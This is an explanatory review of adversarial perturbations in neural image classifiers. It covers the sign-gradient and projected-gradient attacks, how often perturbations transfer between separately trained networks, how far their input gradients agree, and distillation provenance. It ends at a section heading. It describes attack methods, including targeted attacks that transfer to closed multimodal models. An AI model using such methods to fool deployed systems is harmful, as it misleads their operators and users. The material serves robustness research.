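# Transfer of adversarial perturbations and input gradients between independently trained neural networks

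## What adversarial perturbations, input gradients and transfer are

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a trained model err. The model is usually an image classifier. An attacker changes a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to see, and the classifier mislabels the photograph. A perturbation computed on one neural network often causes errors in a separately trained network too, which researchers call transfer.

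Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported both effects in deep networks. Contrary to their expectations, the exact form of a perturbation was not a random result of one training run. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that networks behave almost linearly and learn similar weights from similar data, and gave a fast way to compute the perturbations.

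### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and returns a score for each of k classes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072, with three colour values per pixel. The raw scores z₁, z₂ and so on are the *logits*. The softmax function turns them into probabilities,

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest probability. Training also needs one number for how bad an answer is, the *loss*. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, L(x, y) = −log(q for the correct class y). It is close to zero when the network gives the correct class a probability near 1, and about 4.6 when it gives that class 1%.

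Training differentiates the loss with respect to the network's weights, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the input x. The *input gradient* is the derivative of one scalar output or loss with respect to x. It has d components, each giving the rate at which that scalar changes when only the corresponding input coordinate changes. The *Jacobian* is the matrix of derivatives of all the outputs with respect to all the input coordinates, and each row is the input gradient of one output. For ten classes and the small colour image above, it has 10 rows and 3,072 columns.

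The gradient of the loss is a weighted mix of the Jacobian's rows. For cross-entropy,

∇ₓL = Σᵢ (qᵢ − yᵢ) ∇ₓzᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The weights sum to zero, so adding the same vector to every row of the Jacobian leaves the loss gradient as it was. Two networks can therefore agree in their loss gradients and still differ in their Jacobians. A loss gradient also shrinks towards nothing when the network is confident and right, even if the rows themselves are large.

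### Size limits and the one-step attack

Whether a perturbation δ is small depends on how its size is measured. Its L-infinity size is the largest change it makes to any one coordinate. Its L2 size is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose an image has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, and δ changes each of them by 8/255, or about 0.031. Then δ has an L-infinity size of 0.031 and an L2 size of about 1.74. A perturbation with that L2 size must change more than one pixel value, because a single value can change by at most 1.

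Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation, measured in L2, that would move an image into a chosen wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues fixed an L-infinity limit ε and looked for the perturbation within it that raises the loss most. Minimizing the perturbation's size can hinder transfer, because the smallest perturbation stops just past the decision boundary of the network it was made for, and another network's boundary may lie slightly further out.

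For a small δ the loss at x + δ is roughly L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ, where g is the input gradient of the loss. If each δᵢ must lie between −ε and ε, the sum is largest when every coordinate moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient entry. That gives the *sign-gradient attack*, which the literature calls the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Under an L2 limit the same reasoning gives a step along the gradient itself, scaled to length ε.

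A linear model shows why such small steps can do so much. Take a grey image with 10,000 pixels and a score s = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, positive for "cat" and negative for "dog". Let every weight be either +0.02 or −0.02. An attacker who wants to lower the score changes each pixel by 0.01, one hundredth of its range, against the sign of its weight. The score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

0.01 × (10,000 × 0.02) = 2.

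An image that scored 1.5 now scores −0.5, so its label changes from cat to dog. With 100 pixels and the same weights, the score would have fallen by only 0.02. Random noise also has a much smaller effect than the attack. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.01 with equal probability, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.02, a hundredth of the attack's effect. Goodfellow and colleagues give the attack's effect as εmn for n coordinates with mean absolute weight m, so it grows with the number of coordinates while the L-infinity size stays fixed. They tested this on a linear classifier (logistic regression) that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. With ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rose to 99%.

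Deep networks are not linear, though, which limits the linear explanation of their weakness. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computes exactly where a piecewise-linear network changes from one linear piece to the next. It finds that an image and its sign-gradient counterpart usually lie on different pieces, and that the network changes pieces more often along the sign-gradient direction than along a random one. Many small input changes can still add up to a large change in the output, but these findings weaken the assumption that the gradient at the starting image stays accurate all the way to the edge of the allowed region.

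### Projected gradient descent

The natural repair is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. This is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test of robustness. (The name is slightly confusing, since the attack climbs the loss; it descends the negative of the loss.) The attacker starts at a random point within the limit around x and repeats

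xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns any point that has strayed outside the limit to the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity limit this just means clipping each coordinate to within ε of its original value. Implementations also clip to the valid range of pixel values.

Mądry and colleagues attacked a network trained to resist perturbations on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They allowed changes of up to 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The network correctly classified 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% after the one-step attack and 45.8% after 20 PGD steps of size 2.

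They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were nearly the same, but the end points were far apart, with the perturbations close to right angles to one another. So a network has a great many adversarial perturbations per image that are about equally harmful, and the attack's starting point and step rule determine which one it finds. A perturbation that fails on a second network is thus weak evidence that the two networks have no weakness in common.

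Both attacks as written are *untargeted*, meaning they succeed if the model predicts any wrong class. In a *targeted* attack, the attacker picks a wrong class t, replaces y with t in the loss, and reverses the sign of the step so that the loss for t falls. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) points out that the difference matters on datasets with many similar classes, where an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from Siberian husky to Alaskan malamute.

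### Transfer, and what "independently trained" means

In a transfer experiment, the attacker computes a perturbation on a *source model* and applies it, unchanged, to a *target model*. The target model is the network under attack, even when the attack is untargeted. The attacker doesn't need access to the target's weights or gradients, which is the main reason transfer matters for security. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the usual procedure, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it, and uses the resulting perturbation on the target.

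The *transfer rate* is the share of perturbed inputs fooling the source network that also fool the target (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*). If 800 of 1,000 perturbed images fool the source and 200 of those also fool the target, the rate is 25%. Dividing by all 1,000 would give 20%, so rates with different denominators are not comparable. *Targeted transfer* is stricter because the target must output the specific wrong class the attacker chose. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed early on that two networks sometimes make the same mistake on an untargeted perturbation, but this does not count as targeted transfer because the attacker did not choose that class.

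Two networks are *independently trained* if they start from separate random initialisations and neither uses the other's outputs or weights. Transfer between copies of the same network would need no explanation. Two networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model are not independently trained, because they began with the same weights. Independently trained networks may have the same data and architecture, and in the closest case they share both and differ only in the random seed.

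Besides the initial weights, the seed sets the order of the training examples and the random crops and flips that many training recipes apply to images. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) also includes random operations inside the network, such as dropout, which switches units off at random during training. Changing only some of these is enough to get a different network. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), the standard deviation of test accuracy between runs was 0.160% when all the seeds varied and 0.158% when only the initialisation did. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar result for language models, where changing either the initialisation or the data order alone produced most of the variation in loss that changing both produced.

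Different architectures and different training data make networks less alike. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves with no image in common, and some perturbations still transferred between networks trained on different halves. But both halves came from the same collection. "Independent" here refers to how the networks were trained. Such training does not make them statistically independent, because they have all learned from samples of the same regularities.

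Suppose a second model in the linear example has weights of the same size, ±0.02, whose signs match the first model's on 60% of the pixels. The *gradient agreement*, the cosine similarity between the two models' input gradients at the same input, is then 0.2, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The perturbation that moved the first model's score by 2 moves the second's by 0.4, a fifth as much but still twenty times the effect of random noise. Whether it changes the second model's answer depends on how near the image was to that model's boundary.

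### Distillation and its two signals

*Distillation* trains one model, the *student*, to imitate another, the *teacher*. Its usual form comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which starts from the idea that the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers are informative. For example, a network may give one handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and for another 2 the order may be reversed. The ratio shows which 2s look more like 3s than 7s, but probabilities this small have almost no influence on a cross-entropy loss.

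The remedy is to divide all the logits by a temperature T before the softmax. At T = 20 the classes 2, 3 and 7 in this example have relative weights of about 1, 0.50 and 0.35. If p is the teacher's softened distribution, q the student's at the same temperature, and q¹ the student's at temperature 1, the loss is

λ · T² · H(p, q) + (1 − λ) · H(y, q¹),

where H is the cross-entropy and λ sets how much the teacher counts against the true labels. The factor T² is there because the gradients from the softened targets shrink as 1/T², and without it every change of temperature would also change the balance between the two terms. At very high temperatures the teacher's term amounts to matching the two models' logits, once each set has been shifted to average zero.

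Hinton and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST labels alone, and it made 146 test errors. When they trained this student network to also match the softened outputs of a larger teacher network, it made 74 errors, while the teacher made 67. In another run, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's bias against the unseen class, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, so the teacher's outputs on the other digits must have held a good deal of information about 3s. The loss compares the student's outputs with the teacher's only at the training inputs. It does not constrain how the outputs change around those inputs, so some methods also train the student to match the teacher's Jacobian.

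A *training signal* is anything the student learns from in this way. A *provenance signal* is evidence, available afterwards, that a model was distilled from a particular teacher. Demand for such evidence has grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three AI laboratories of extracting over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar charges against six companies based in China. Both documents treat distillation itself as a legitimate technique, and the dispute is over whose model a developer distilled and whether it had permission.

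*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) treats detection as deciding whether a given student was distilled from a given teacher, or which of several candidate teachers it was distilled from. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) finds that distillation is hard to detect in language models without a baseline, and easier to detect when an earlier checkpoint of the same student is available for comparison. Some comparison of this kind is necessary. Suppose a teacher's perturbation fools 60% of *distilled copies*, the models trained on that teacher's outputs. If it also fools 60% of *reference models*, which were trained for the same task without those outputs, then fooling a given model is no evidence that the model was distilled. If it fools only 10% of reference models, then fooling a given model multiplies the odds of distillation by six.

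A training signal does not have to be exclusive in this way. A gradient direction common to every network trained on the task might well help a student, though the student could have got it from any other teacher, or perhaps from the data. It helps to write the input gradient of a network m as

gₘ(x) = c(x) + rₘ(x),

where c is the *shared component*, common to networks trained on the task, and rₘ is the *model-specific component*, which varies from one trained network to the next. How large is each part, and which of them does a perturbation or a Jacobian mostly reveal? On the answer depends whether either can teach a student anything about one particular teacher, or show where a student came from.

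## How often perturbations transfer, and between which models

Published transfer rates between separately trained image classifiers range from under 1% to over 90%. Some of this variation comes from how similar the two models are, but much of it comes from the size of the perturbations and how researchers count a success, so a rate means little without those two details.

### What a fair figure needs

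Classifiers also misclassify some unperturbed images, so counting every error on perturbed images as a transfer can overstate the transfer rate. Szegedy and colleagues perturbed training digits to fool a small neural network, then tested them on a linear classifier trained with a strong penalty on large weights. The linear classifier misclassified 21.1% of the perturbed digits and 21.2% of the unperturbed ones, so the perturbations did not raise its error rate.

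Testing only on images that both models classify correctly before the attack avoids counting mistakes the second model would have made anyway. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tested networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With one attack, a second network misclassified 32% of all the images they had perturbed to fool the first. Among images that the first network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, the second misclassified only 13%. Networks of this design misclassify about 22% of clean images, which accounts for most of the gap. Even the 13% may be slightly high, because it can include images that the second network misclassified before the attack.

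Random noise of the same size is another baseline. If noise causes as many errors as the perturbation does, the target is merely fragile, and its errors are not evidence that it has anything in common with the source.

Transfer rates also depend on how large the perturbation is allowed to be. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks on a standard ResNet-50 and tested the perturbed images on three other architectures, using 500 images that every model had classified correctly. Under an L-infinity limit of 16/255, which is common in this literature, the best attack fooled the other models on 71.9% of images on average. Under a limit of 4/255, the rate was 14.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that large perturbations damage the image enough to cause errors in almost any model. That is plausible, but the drop alone doesn't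 prove it, because a shorter step along a shared direction would also fool fewer models. Targeted attacks are a better test, because general damage rarely pushes an image into one particular class out of 1,000. At 16/255, the best targeted success rate was 11.7%, and the rate for plain PGD was zero.

When an untargeted perturbation transfers, the two models may also make different errors. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) sorted the outcomes into three kinds: the target classifies the image correctly, gives the same wrong class as the source, or gives a different wrong class. They used three ten-class image collections and 2,000 test images that all the models classified correctly. Most of the fooled targets made the same mistake as the source. Across pairs of models, the share of same mistakes had a correlation above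 0.99 with the overall transfer rate.

A target that picked among the nine wrong classes at random would match the source one time in nine, so the agreement is well above chance. Some of it would arise between any two networks, because a cat is easier to turn into a dog than into a lorry. Different mistakes persisted even between networks with the same architecture and initial weights, making up about 20% of outcomes for a targeted one-step attack on one dataset. Larger perturbations produced more matching mistakes without reducing the different ones. A matching wrong class is therefore better evidence of what two models share than an error alone.

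### The same architecture with a new seed

The easiest case is two networks that differ only in their random seed. Kurakin and colleagues trained two such copies of Inception v3, an image classifier. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, one-step perturbations transferred 56% of the time in one direction and 58% in the other. An iterative attack reached 46% and 41%. A second iterative attack, which aimed for the class to which the source model assigned the lowest probability, reached 13% and 15%, even though any error by the target model counted as a success.

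The iterative attacks were more effective on the source network. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that such attacks overfit to the source's parameters, which would mean that the extra steps exploit more of what is specific to that network. They did not test this further.

If the first copy were a teacher and the second a reference model, one-step perturbations would do little to distinguish a distilled copy from the reference model, because they transfer to the reference model more than half the time. The attack that transfers at 13% could distinguish them better, provided that it fools distilled copies more often than it fools the reference model.

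Perturbations don't always transfer, even between networks that differ only in their random seed. According to Waseda and colleagues, Nakkiran built perturbations that fool the network they were made on but not a second network with the same architecture and training data.

Some of the agreement between seeds may also have little to do with what the networks have learned. In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) measured the angle between the adversarial directions of two networks after every training step. The networks had different initial weights and learned from different batches of cat and dog photographs. Before training, the directions were almost perpendicular, as expected of random directions in 3,072 dimensions. After one step, the angle had fallen below 40 degrees, although both networks' accuracy was still 50%, the level of chance.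 However, BenShmuel subtracted every angle above 90 degrees from 180, so opposite directions count as aligned. An opposite direction would make the target network more confident in the right answer, so these angles cannot be used to estimate transfer rates.

### Separate training data

As part of the first transfer experiments, Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of MNIST. They perturbed test digits to fool a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, trained on one half. A network of the same design trained on the other half misclassified 5.9% of the perturbed digits, compared with 2.1% of clean digits and 2.4% of digits with random noise of about the same size. A network with larger layers, trained on the same half as the first, misclassified 26.2% of the perturbed digits.

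This transfer is weak, but the perturbations were minimal. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged them from a root-mean-square change of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, the error of the network trained on the other half rose to 43%, and that of the larger network to 98%. Noise of the same size left both error rates below 3%. The original perturbations were already in a direction that harmed the other networks, but they were too small to cause many errors.

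Three years later, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, split MNIST further, into five sets of 10,000 digits, and trained a network on each. At least 49% of sign-gradient perturbations transferred between every pair of these networks. Between logistic regression models, which are linear, the rate was above 94%. These rates are higher than the 5.9% in the earlier experiment probably mostly because the perturbations were larger. Papernot and colleagues changed pixels by up to 0.3 of their range, about five times the earlier root-mean-square change and enough for a person to see plainly.

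### A different architecture

In the experiments of Kurakin and colleagues, small design changes had little effect on transfer. Replacing the activation function in Inception v3 left the one-step transfer rate unchanged at 58% to 59%. Moving to the newer Inception v4 lowered that rate to between 47% and 51%, and the rate for the first iterative attack to about 30%.

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared five ImageNet networks (three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) on 100 images that all five classified correctly. Untargeted perturbations made for one network fooled another on 61% to 95% of the images. Perturbations made for one ResNet fooled the other ResNets no more often than perturbations made for VGG-16 did, but 100 images are too few to reliably detect a difference of a few percentage points.

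These perturbations were also large, changing pixel values by about 23 on the 0-to-255 scale (root mean square), more than a 16/255 limit allows. When Liu and colleagues kept the change below 2, the perturbations still fooled their source model but did not transfer well. Wang and colleagues used a 16/255 limit and newer target models, and found far less transfer from PGD, an ordinary attack. Perturbations made for ResNet-50 fooled ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, on 8.8% of images, and the transformers Swin and ViT (which process an image as a set of patches) on 6.8% and 3.0%.

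Targeted transfer was harder to achieve from the start. Liu and colleagues found that perturbations made for a single network almost never produced the attacker's chosen class in another. When they computed each perturbation on several source networks together, a large proportion of targeted attacks transferred. Some even worked on Clarifai.com, a commercial image classifier whose architecture, training data and training method they did not know. A perturbation that has to fool several networks at once cannot depend on features peculiar to one of them, so this result is consistent with the idea that perturbations have a component shared across networks. For the same reason, such a perturbation is poorly suited to testing for anything specific to one teacher.

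Transfer rates between two models also often depend on which one is the source. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models in 306 ordered pairs and found that VGG-16 and VGG-19 were much better sources than the rest. Perturbations from VGG-16 transferred well to Inception v2, but those from Inception v2 transferred poorly to VGG. The paper's rates are fractions of all perturbations, including those that failed on their source model. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that large networks are worse sources than small ones when both have good test accuracy. A symmetric similarity score cannot by itself explain a difference between the two directions.

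### A different learning method

Papernot and colleagues also tested transfer beyond neural networks. They trained a neural network, a logistic regression model, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same digits. Perturbations made for logistic regression fooled the support vector machine on 91.4% of digits and the decision tree on 87.4%. The neural network was the most resistant target, with error rates from 0.8% to 38.3% depending on which model the perturbations were made for. The decision tree was the most vulnerable, with error rates from 47.2% to 89.3%.

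It is hard to infer much about shared weaknesses from these numbers. Most of the perturbations shifted pixels by up to a quarter of their range. A decision tree classifies by comparing individual pixels with thresholds, so it may fail under many shifts of that size, however they were produced. The perturbations made for the tree were also only about a tenth as large as the others, which made them less likely to fool other models.

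Changing the training objective is a harder test of whether neural networks share a common weakness. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compared networks trained on images in four ways: with labels, by matching different views of the same picture, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise. Perturbations made under one objective transferred poorly to networks trained under another. Each attack used its source network's training objective, so differences between the attacks could explain some of the poor transfer. If the result holds up, the shared component of the input gradient depends on the task and how the networks learn it, not only on the images.

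### Which source models transfer best

The largest improvement from changing the source model came, unexpectedly, from *adversarial training*, which trains a network on perturbed images so that it resists them. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) used each of several versions of ResNet-50 as the source of targeted attacks. Some were standard, and others were trained to resist perturbations up to a given L2 length. The attacks perturbed 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a randomly assigned target class, under a limit of 16/255. The table shows the share of images that each target model put in the attacker's chosen class, with the same attack method throughout.

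| Target model | Standard source | Source robust to length 0.1 | Source robust to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet50 V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Perturbations from the standard source transfer to convolutional networks far more often than the results of Liu and colleagues would suggest, because attacks have improved. They rarely transfer to the two transformers. CLIP is the extreme case, since it was trained to match images with captions and not on the ImageNet labels. Making the source very slightly robust improves transfer to every target, but making it more robust brings further gains only on the transformers. Springer and colleagues did not exclude images that the targets already misclassified, but this hardly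 matters with random target classes, because a target seldom assigns a clean image to the chosen class.

They conclude that slightly robust networks share features with every standard network they tested, whereas two standard networks may share very few. If so, shared features should account for a larger fraction of a robust network's input gradient than of a standard network's.

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) tested more architectures. It used perturbations made on four small source networks to attack eight larger target networks, with a standard and an adversarially trained version of each. It reports the targets' accuracy on 2,000 perturbed ImageNet images, so lower accuracy means more transfer. Switching from standard to adversarially trained sources lowered the accuracy of standard targets from 32.9% to 26.6% and that of adversarially trained targets from 48.1%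 to 13.2%.

Both of those comparisons are fair because they hold the targets fixed. Awad and colleagues also compare the 13.2% with the 26.6% and infer that adversarially trained networks share a vulnerability with one another. This inference is weaker because they drew the images at random, so the accuracies include mistakes that the targets would have made without the attack. Adversarial training often lowers a network's accuracy on clean images, which may partly explain the lower figure.

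Wang and colleagues tested the same idea more strictly, with a limit of 4/255 and only images that all the models classified correctly. Among four adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures, an average of 5.8% of PGD perturbations transferred. From a standard ResNet-50, an average of 2.8% transferred to three other standard architectures, and 0.4% to an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Since the source and target in that last case are both ResNet-50s, a shared architecture evidently does not guarantee transfer when the training differs this much.

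The 5.8% transfer rate is low partly because robust classifiers are hard to fool at all. Even attacks computed directly on them succeeded on only 14% to 42% of images. Transfer between robust classifiers succeeded at about 10% to 32% of the direct rate, so they do seem to share some weaknesses. But the work's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", is too strong for classifiers, because the transferred attack fails on roughly 94% of images.

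The evidence for the subtitle comes mainly from *purifiers*, programs that try to remove perturbations from an image before it reaches a classifier. Perturbations computed through one purifier succeeded on an average of 80.4% of images across eight other purifiers and the undefended classifier. All of these systems used the same ResNet-50 classifier, so this is not transfer between independently trained models. But the shared classifier doesn't fully explain the result, because perturbations that Wang and colleagues computed through a simple blurring filter got past one of the stronger purifiers on only 7.4% of images.

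### Vision-language models

Models that answer questions about pictures usually consist of an image encoder, often CLIP or a similar model, connected to a language model. Wang and colleagues kept the language model fixed and changed only the encoder. Perturbations made with standard CLIP caused errors on at most 0.6% of images when the system used one of three robust encoders. Between the robust encoders, the rate was 6.0% to 11.8%, not far below the roughly 13% that direct attacks achieved. However, high transfer among these encoders is to be expected, because they are all fine-tuned versions of CLIP and feed the same language model.

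In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) show examples of successful targeted transfer to commercial models. The perturbed picture looks nearly unchanged to a person, but the model describes content that the attacker chose. They report that their attack consistently does better than earlier ones, which they judge to still have limited effect on advanced closed models. As of late 2026, then, targeted transfer to commercial models is possible but much harder than making an ordinary classifier err. It is unclear what this shows about independently trained networks, because the attackers work from open encoders such as CLIP, and outsiders cannot check whether a closed model's encoder descends from one of them.

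## How far the input gradients of separately trained networks agree

Transfer rates measure only indirectly what two networks have in common, because they also depend on the size of the perturbation and on how near each image lies to the target's decision boundary. Gradient agreement, the cosine between two networks' input gradients, is a more direct measure. Early evidence suggested very little agreement. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were almost orthogonal, although large perturbations often transferred between them.

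Two later studies trained many copies of the same network with different seeds. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, concluded that the differences between seeds outweigh what the networks have in common. Wang, Siskind and Wang (2024), in *Great Minds Think Alike*, concluded that networks converge on a common gradient direction as they get larger. A short calculation shows why these results are compatible, even though they seem to conflict.

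### Two experiments with many seeds

Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies each of three image classifiers (VGG19, ResNet18 and ResNet101) on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. For every validation image they computed the input gradient of a logit in each of the 30 networks. They avoided the gradients of probabilities, which shrink to nothing when a network is confident. They then took the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of each gradient entry over the networks, and defined a signal-to-noise ratio,

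SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. A ratio of 1 would mean that the common signal and the variation between seeds are equally large. The averages for the six combinations of network and dataset ran from 0.435 to 0.589, so the noise was about 1.7 to 2.3 times as large as the signal. These were not badly trained networks. The ResNet18s classified 87% to 89% of the Imagenette validation images correctly.

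Wang, Siskind and Wang trained 100 networks at each of five widths, with 10 to 160 channels in the first layer. They did this for shallow and deep versions of a plain convolutional network and of a ResNet, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImagenet (small photographs in 200 classes). For each test image, they scaled every network's gradient to length 1 and averaged the 100 gradients at each width to get a mean direction. Within each architecture, the mean directions for different widths and depths were nearly the same, with cosines close to 1. The gradients of two individual networks agreed far less, but their agreement increased as either network became wider.

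Agreement between single networks can be low. In one set of comparisons, the input gradients of networks that differed in both initialisation and data order had an average cosine of 0.075. Two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image typically have a cosine within about 1/√3072, or 0.018, of zero. Chance cannot explain the observed cosine, because it is about four times that size and is an average over many images and many pairs of networks. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the corresponding figure for random directions is only 0.0026, so gradients "almost at right angles" may still agree well above chance.

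The agreement comes from training. When Wang, Siskind and Wang repeated the measurement on untrained networks, the cosines clustered around zero.

### A shared component plus noise

Splitting each gradient into a shared component c and a model-specific component r reconciles the two results. For a fixed architecture, training recipe and image, c is the average gradient over all possible seeds. The model-specific components rᵢ therefore average to zero over seeds, and they are independent for independently trained networks. If V is the average squared length of rᵢ, the signal-to-noise ratio is ‖c‖/√V.

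Now take two networks. In the expected dot product of their gradients, every term that contains an r vanishes, which leaves ‖c‖². Each gradient has an expected squared length of ‖c‖² + V. Dividing the one by the other gives

expected cosine ≈ ‖c‖² / (‖c‖² + V) = SNR² / (1 + SNR²).

At an SNR of 0.59 this is about 0.26. The shared component makes up the same fraction of the squared length of a single network's gradient, so roughly a quarter of the squared length is common to all seeds and the rest is specific to that network.

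Averaging over m networks leaves c as it was and reduces the squared length of the noise from V to V/m. Two averages over separate sets of m networks should therefore agree at about

SNR² / (SNR² + 1/m),

which is 0.97 for an SNR of 0.59 and m = 100. Networks that look mostly noisy one at a time can thus have nearly identical averages. The table applies both formulas to the ratios that Woerl and colleagues measured.

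| Network and images | Measured SNR | Implied cosine, two single networks | Implied cosine, two averages of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 0.436 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.555 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| ResNet101, CIFAR-10 | 0.435 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| VGG19, Imagenette | 0.585 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| ResNet18, Imagenette | 0.589 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| ResNet101, Imagenette | 0.444 | 0.16 | 0.95 |

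This derivation is an approximation made here to compare the two studies. The first formula is exact for gradients scaled to length 1, because the expected cosine then equals the squared length of the mean gradient, as Wang, Siskind and Wang note. Woerl and colleagues did not rescale their gradients, so the formula tends to give too low a cosine if some networks have longer gradients than others.

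In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) use the same ratio for another kind of noise, the change in one network's gradient when the image changes slightly. They warn that an average cosine can differ from this ratio, and for a standard ResNet-50 they measured an average cosine 0.15 higher. However, they compared changed images with the original, which is not quite the same as comparing two independent draws.

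An error in the other direction arises because the mean of 30 gradients still contains a thirtieth of the noise, in squared length, which inflates the measured signal. Correcting for this lowers the figure from 0.26 to 0.24. "About a quarter" is a fair summary for these ResNet18s, but the second decimal is not very reliable.

The cosine between two networks' gradients is not always about a quarter. The average cosine of 0.075 corresponds to an SNR of 0.29, and the average gradients of two separate sets of 100 such networks would have a cosine of about 0.89. The training recipes may explain part of the difference, since Wang, Siskind and Wang trained without random crops or flips and until the training loss was close to zero. Woerl and colleagues also saw an effect of the recipe. Their ResNet18s on Imagenette reached an SNR of 0.79 with plain stochastic gradient descent and 0.59 with the faster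 method they used elsewhere, which implies cosines of 0.38 and 0.26.

Both studies mainly used logit gradients, whereas an attacker usually follows the gradient of the loss. Wang, Siskind and Wang repeated their comparison with the gradients of probabilities and again found that agreement rose with network width.

### Why a small network agrees more with a large one

They found that a small network's gradient agrees more with a large network's than with another small network's, even if the two small ones differ only in their seeds. This seems paradoxical because one would expect near-copies to be the most alike.

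The split removes the puzzle. Suppose that two small networks have an expected cosine of 0.10 and two large ones 0.40. Each small network then has a cosine of √0.10, or 0.32, with the shared direction, and each large one has √0.40, or 0.63. Because the model-specific parts are independent, the only thing that a small and a large network have in common is the shared direction, and their expected cosine is the product, 0.32 × 0.63 = 0.20. This is twice the agreement between the two small networks. Replacing one of the small networks with a large one simply removes some noise from the comparison. Wang, Siskind and Wang state the rule as

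ρ(k₁, k₂) ≈ √( ρ(k₁, k₁) · ρ(k₂, k₂) ),

where ρ(k₁, k₂) is the expected cosine between networks of widths k₁ and k₂.

The rule holds only if both widths have the same mean direction, which is why the near-perfect match of the averages matters. If the mean directions differ, the right-hand side has to be multiplied by the cosine between them. This match also means that high agreement with a particular large network doesn't indicate a special relation to it, since any network with little noise would agree just as well.

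The near-perfect match held within each architecture. Wang, Siskind and Wang call the mean direction an intrinsic property of the architecture, but in their conclusion they suggest that it has more to do with the dataset. Both explanations may be partly right, because averaging over seeds removes what is specific to one training run but keeps what the architecture and the task contribute. ResNets therefore probably share a somewhat larger component of their gradients with each other than with other kinds of network.

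Woerl and colleagues trained 20 networks for each combination of width and depth on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. The SNR rose roughly as the square root of the width, which they attribute to averaging over more paths through the network. This can't be the full explanation, because it implies that doubling the width would do as much as averaging two networks, and Wang, Siskind and Wang found that averaging separate networks approaches the mean direction much faster than widening a single one.

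Agreement rose with width, but on CIFAR-100 and TinyImagenet it had an extra peak at a width of about 10, where the network's capacity is comparable to the dataset's difficulty. At a given width, agreement was lower on the harder datasets.

### Depth, non-linearity and initial weights

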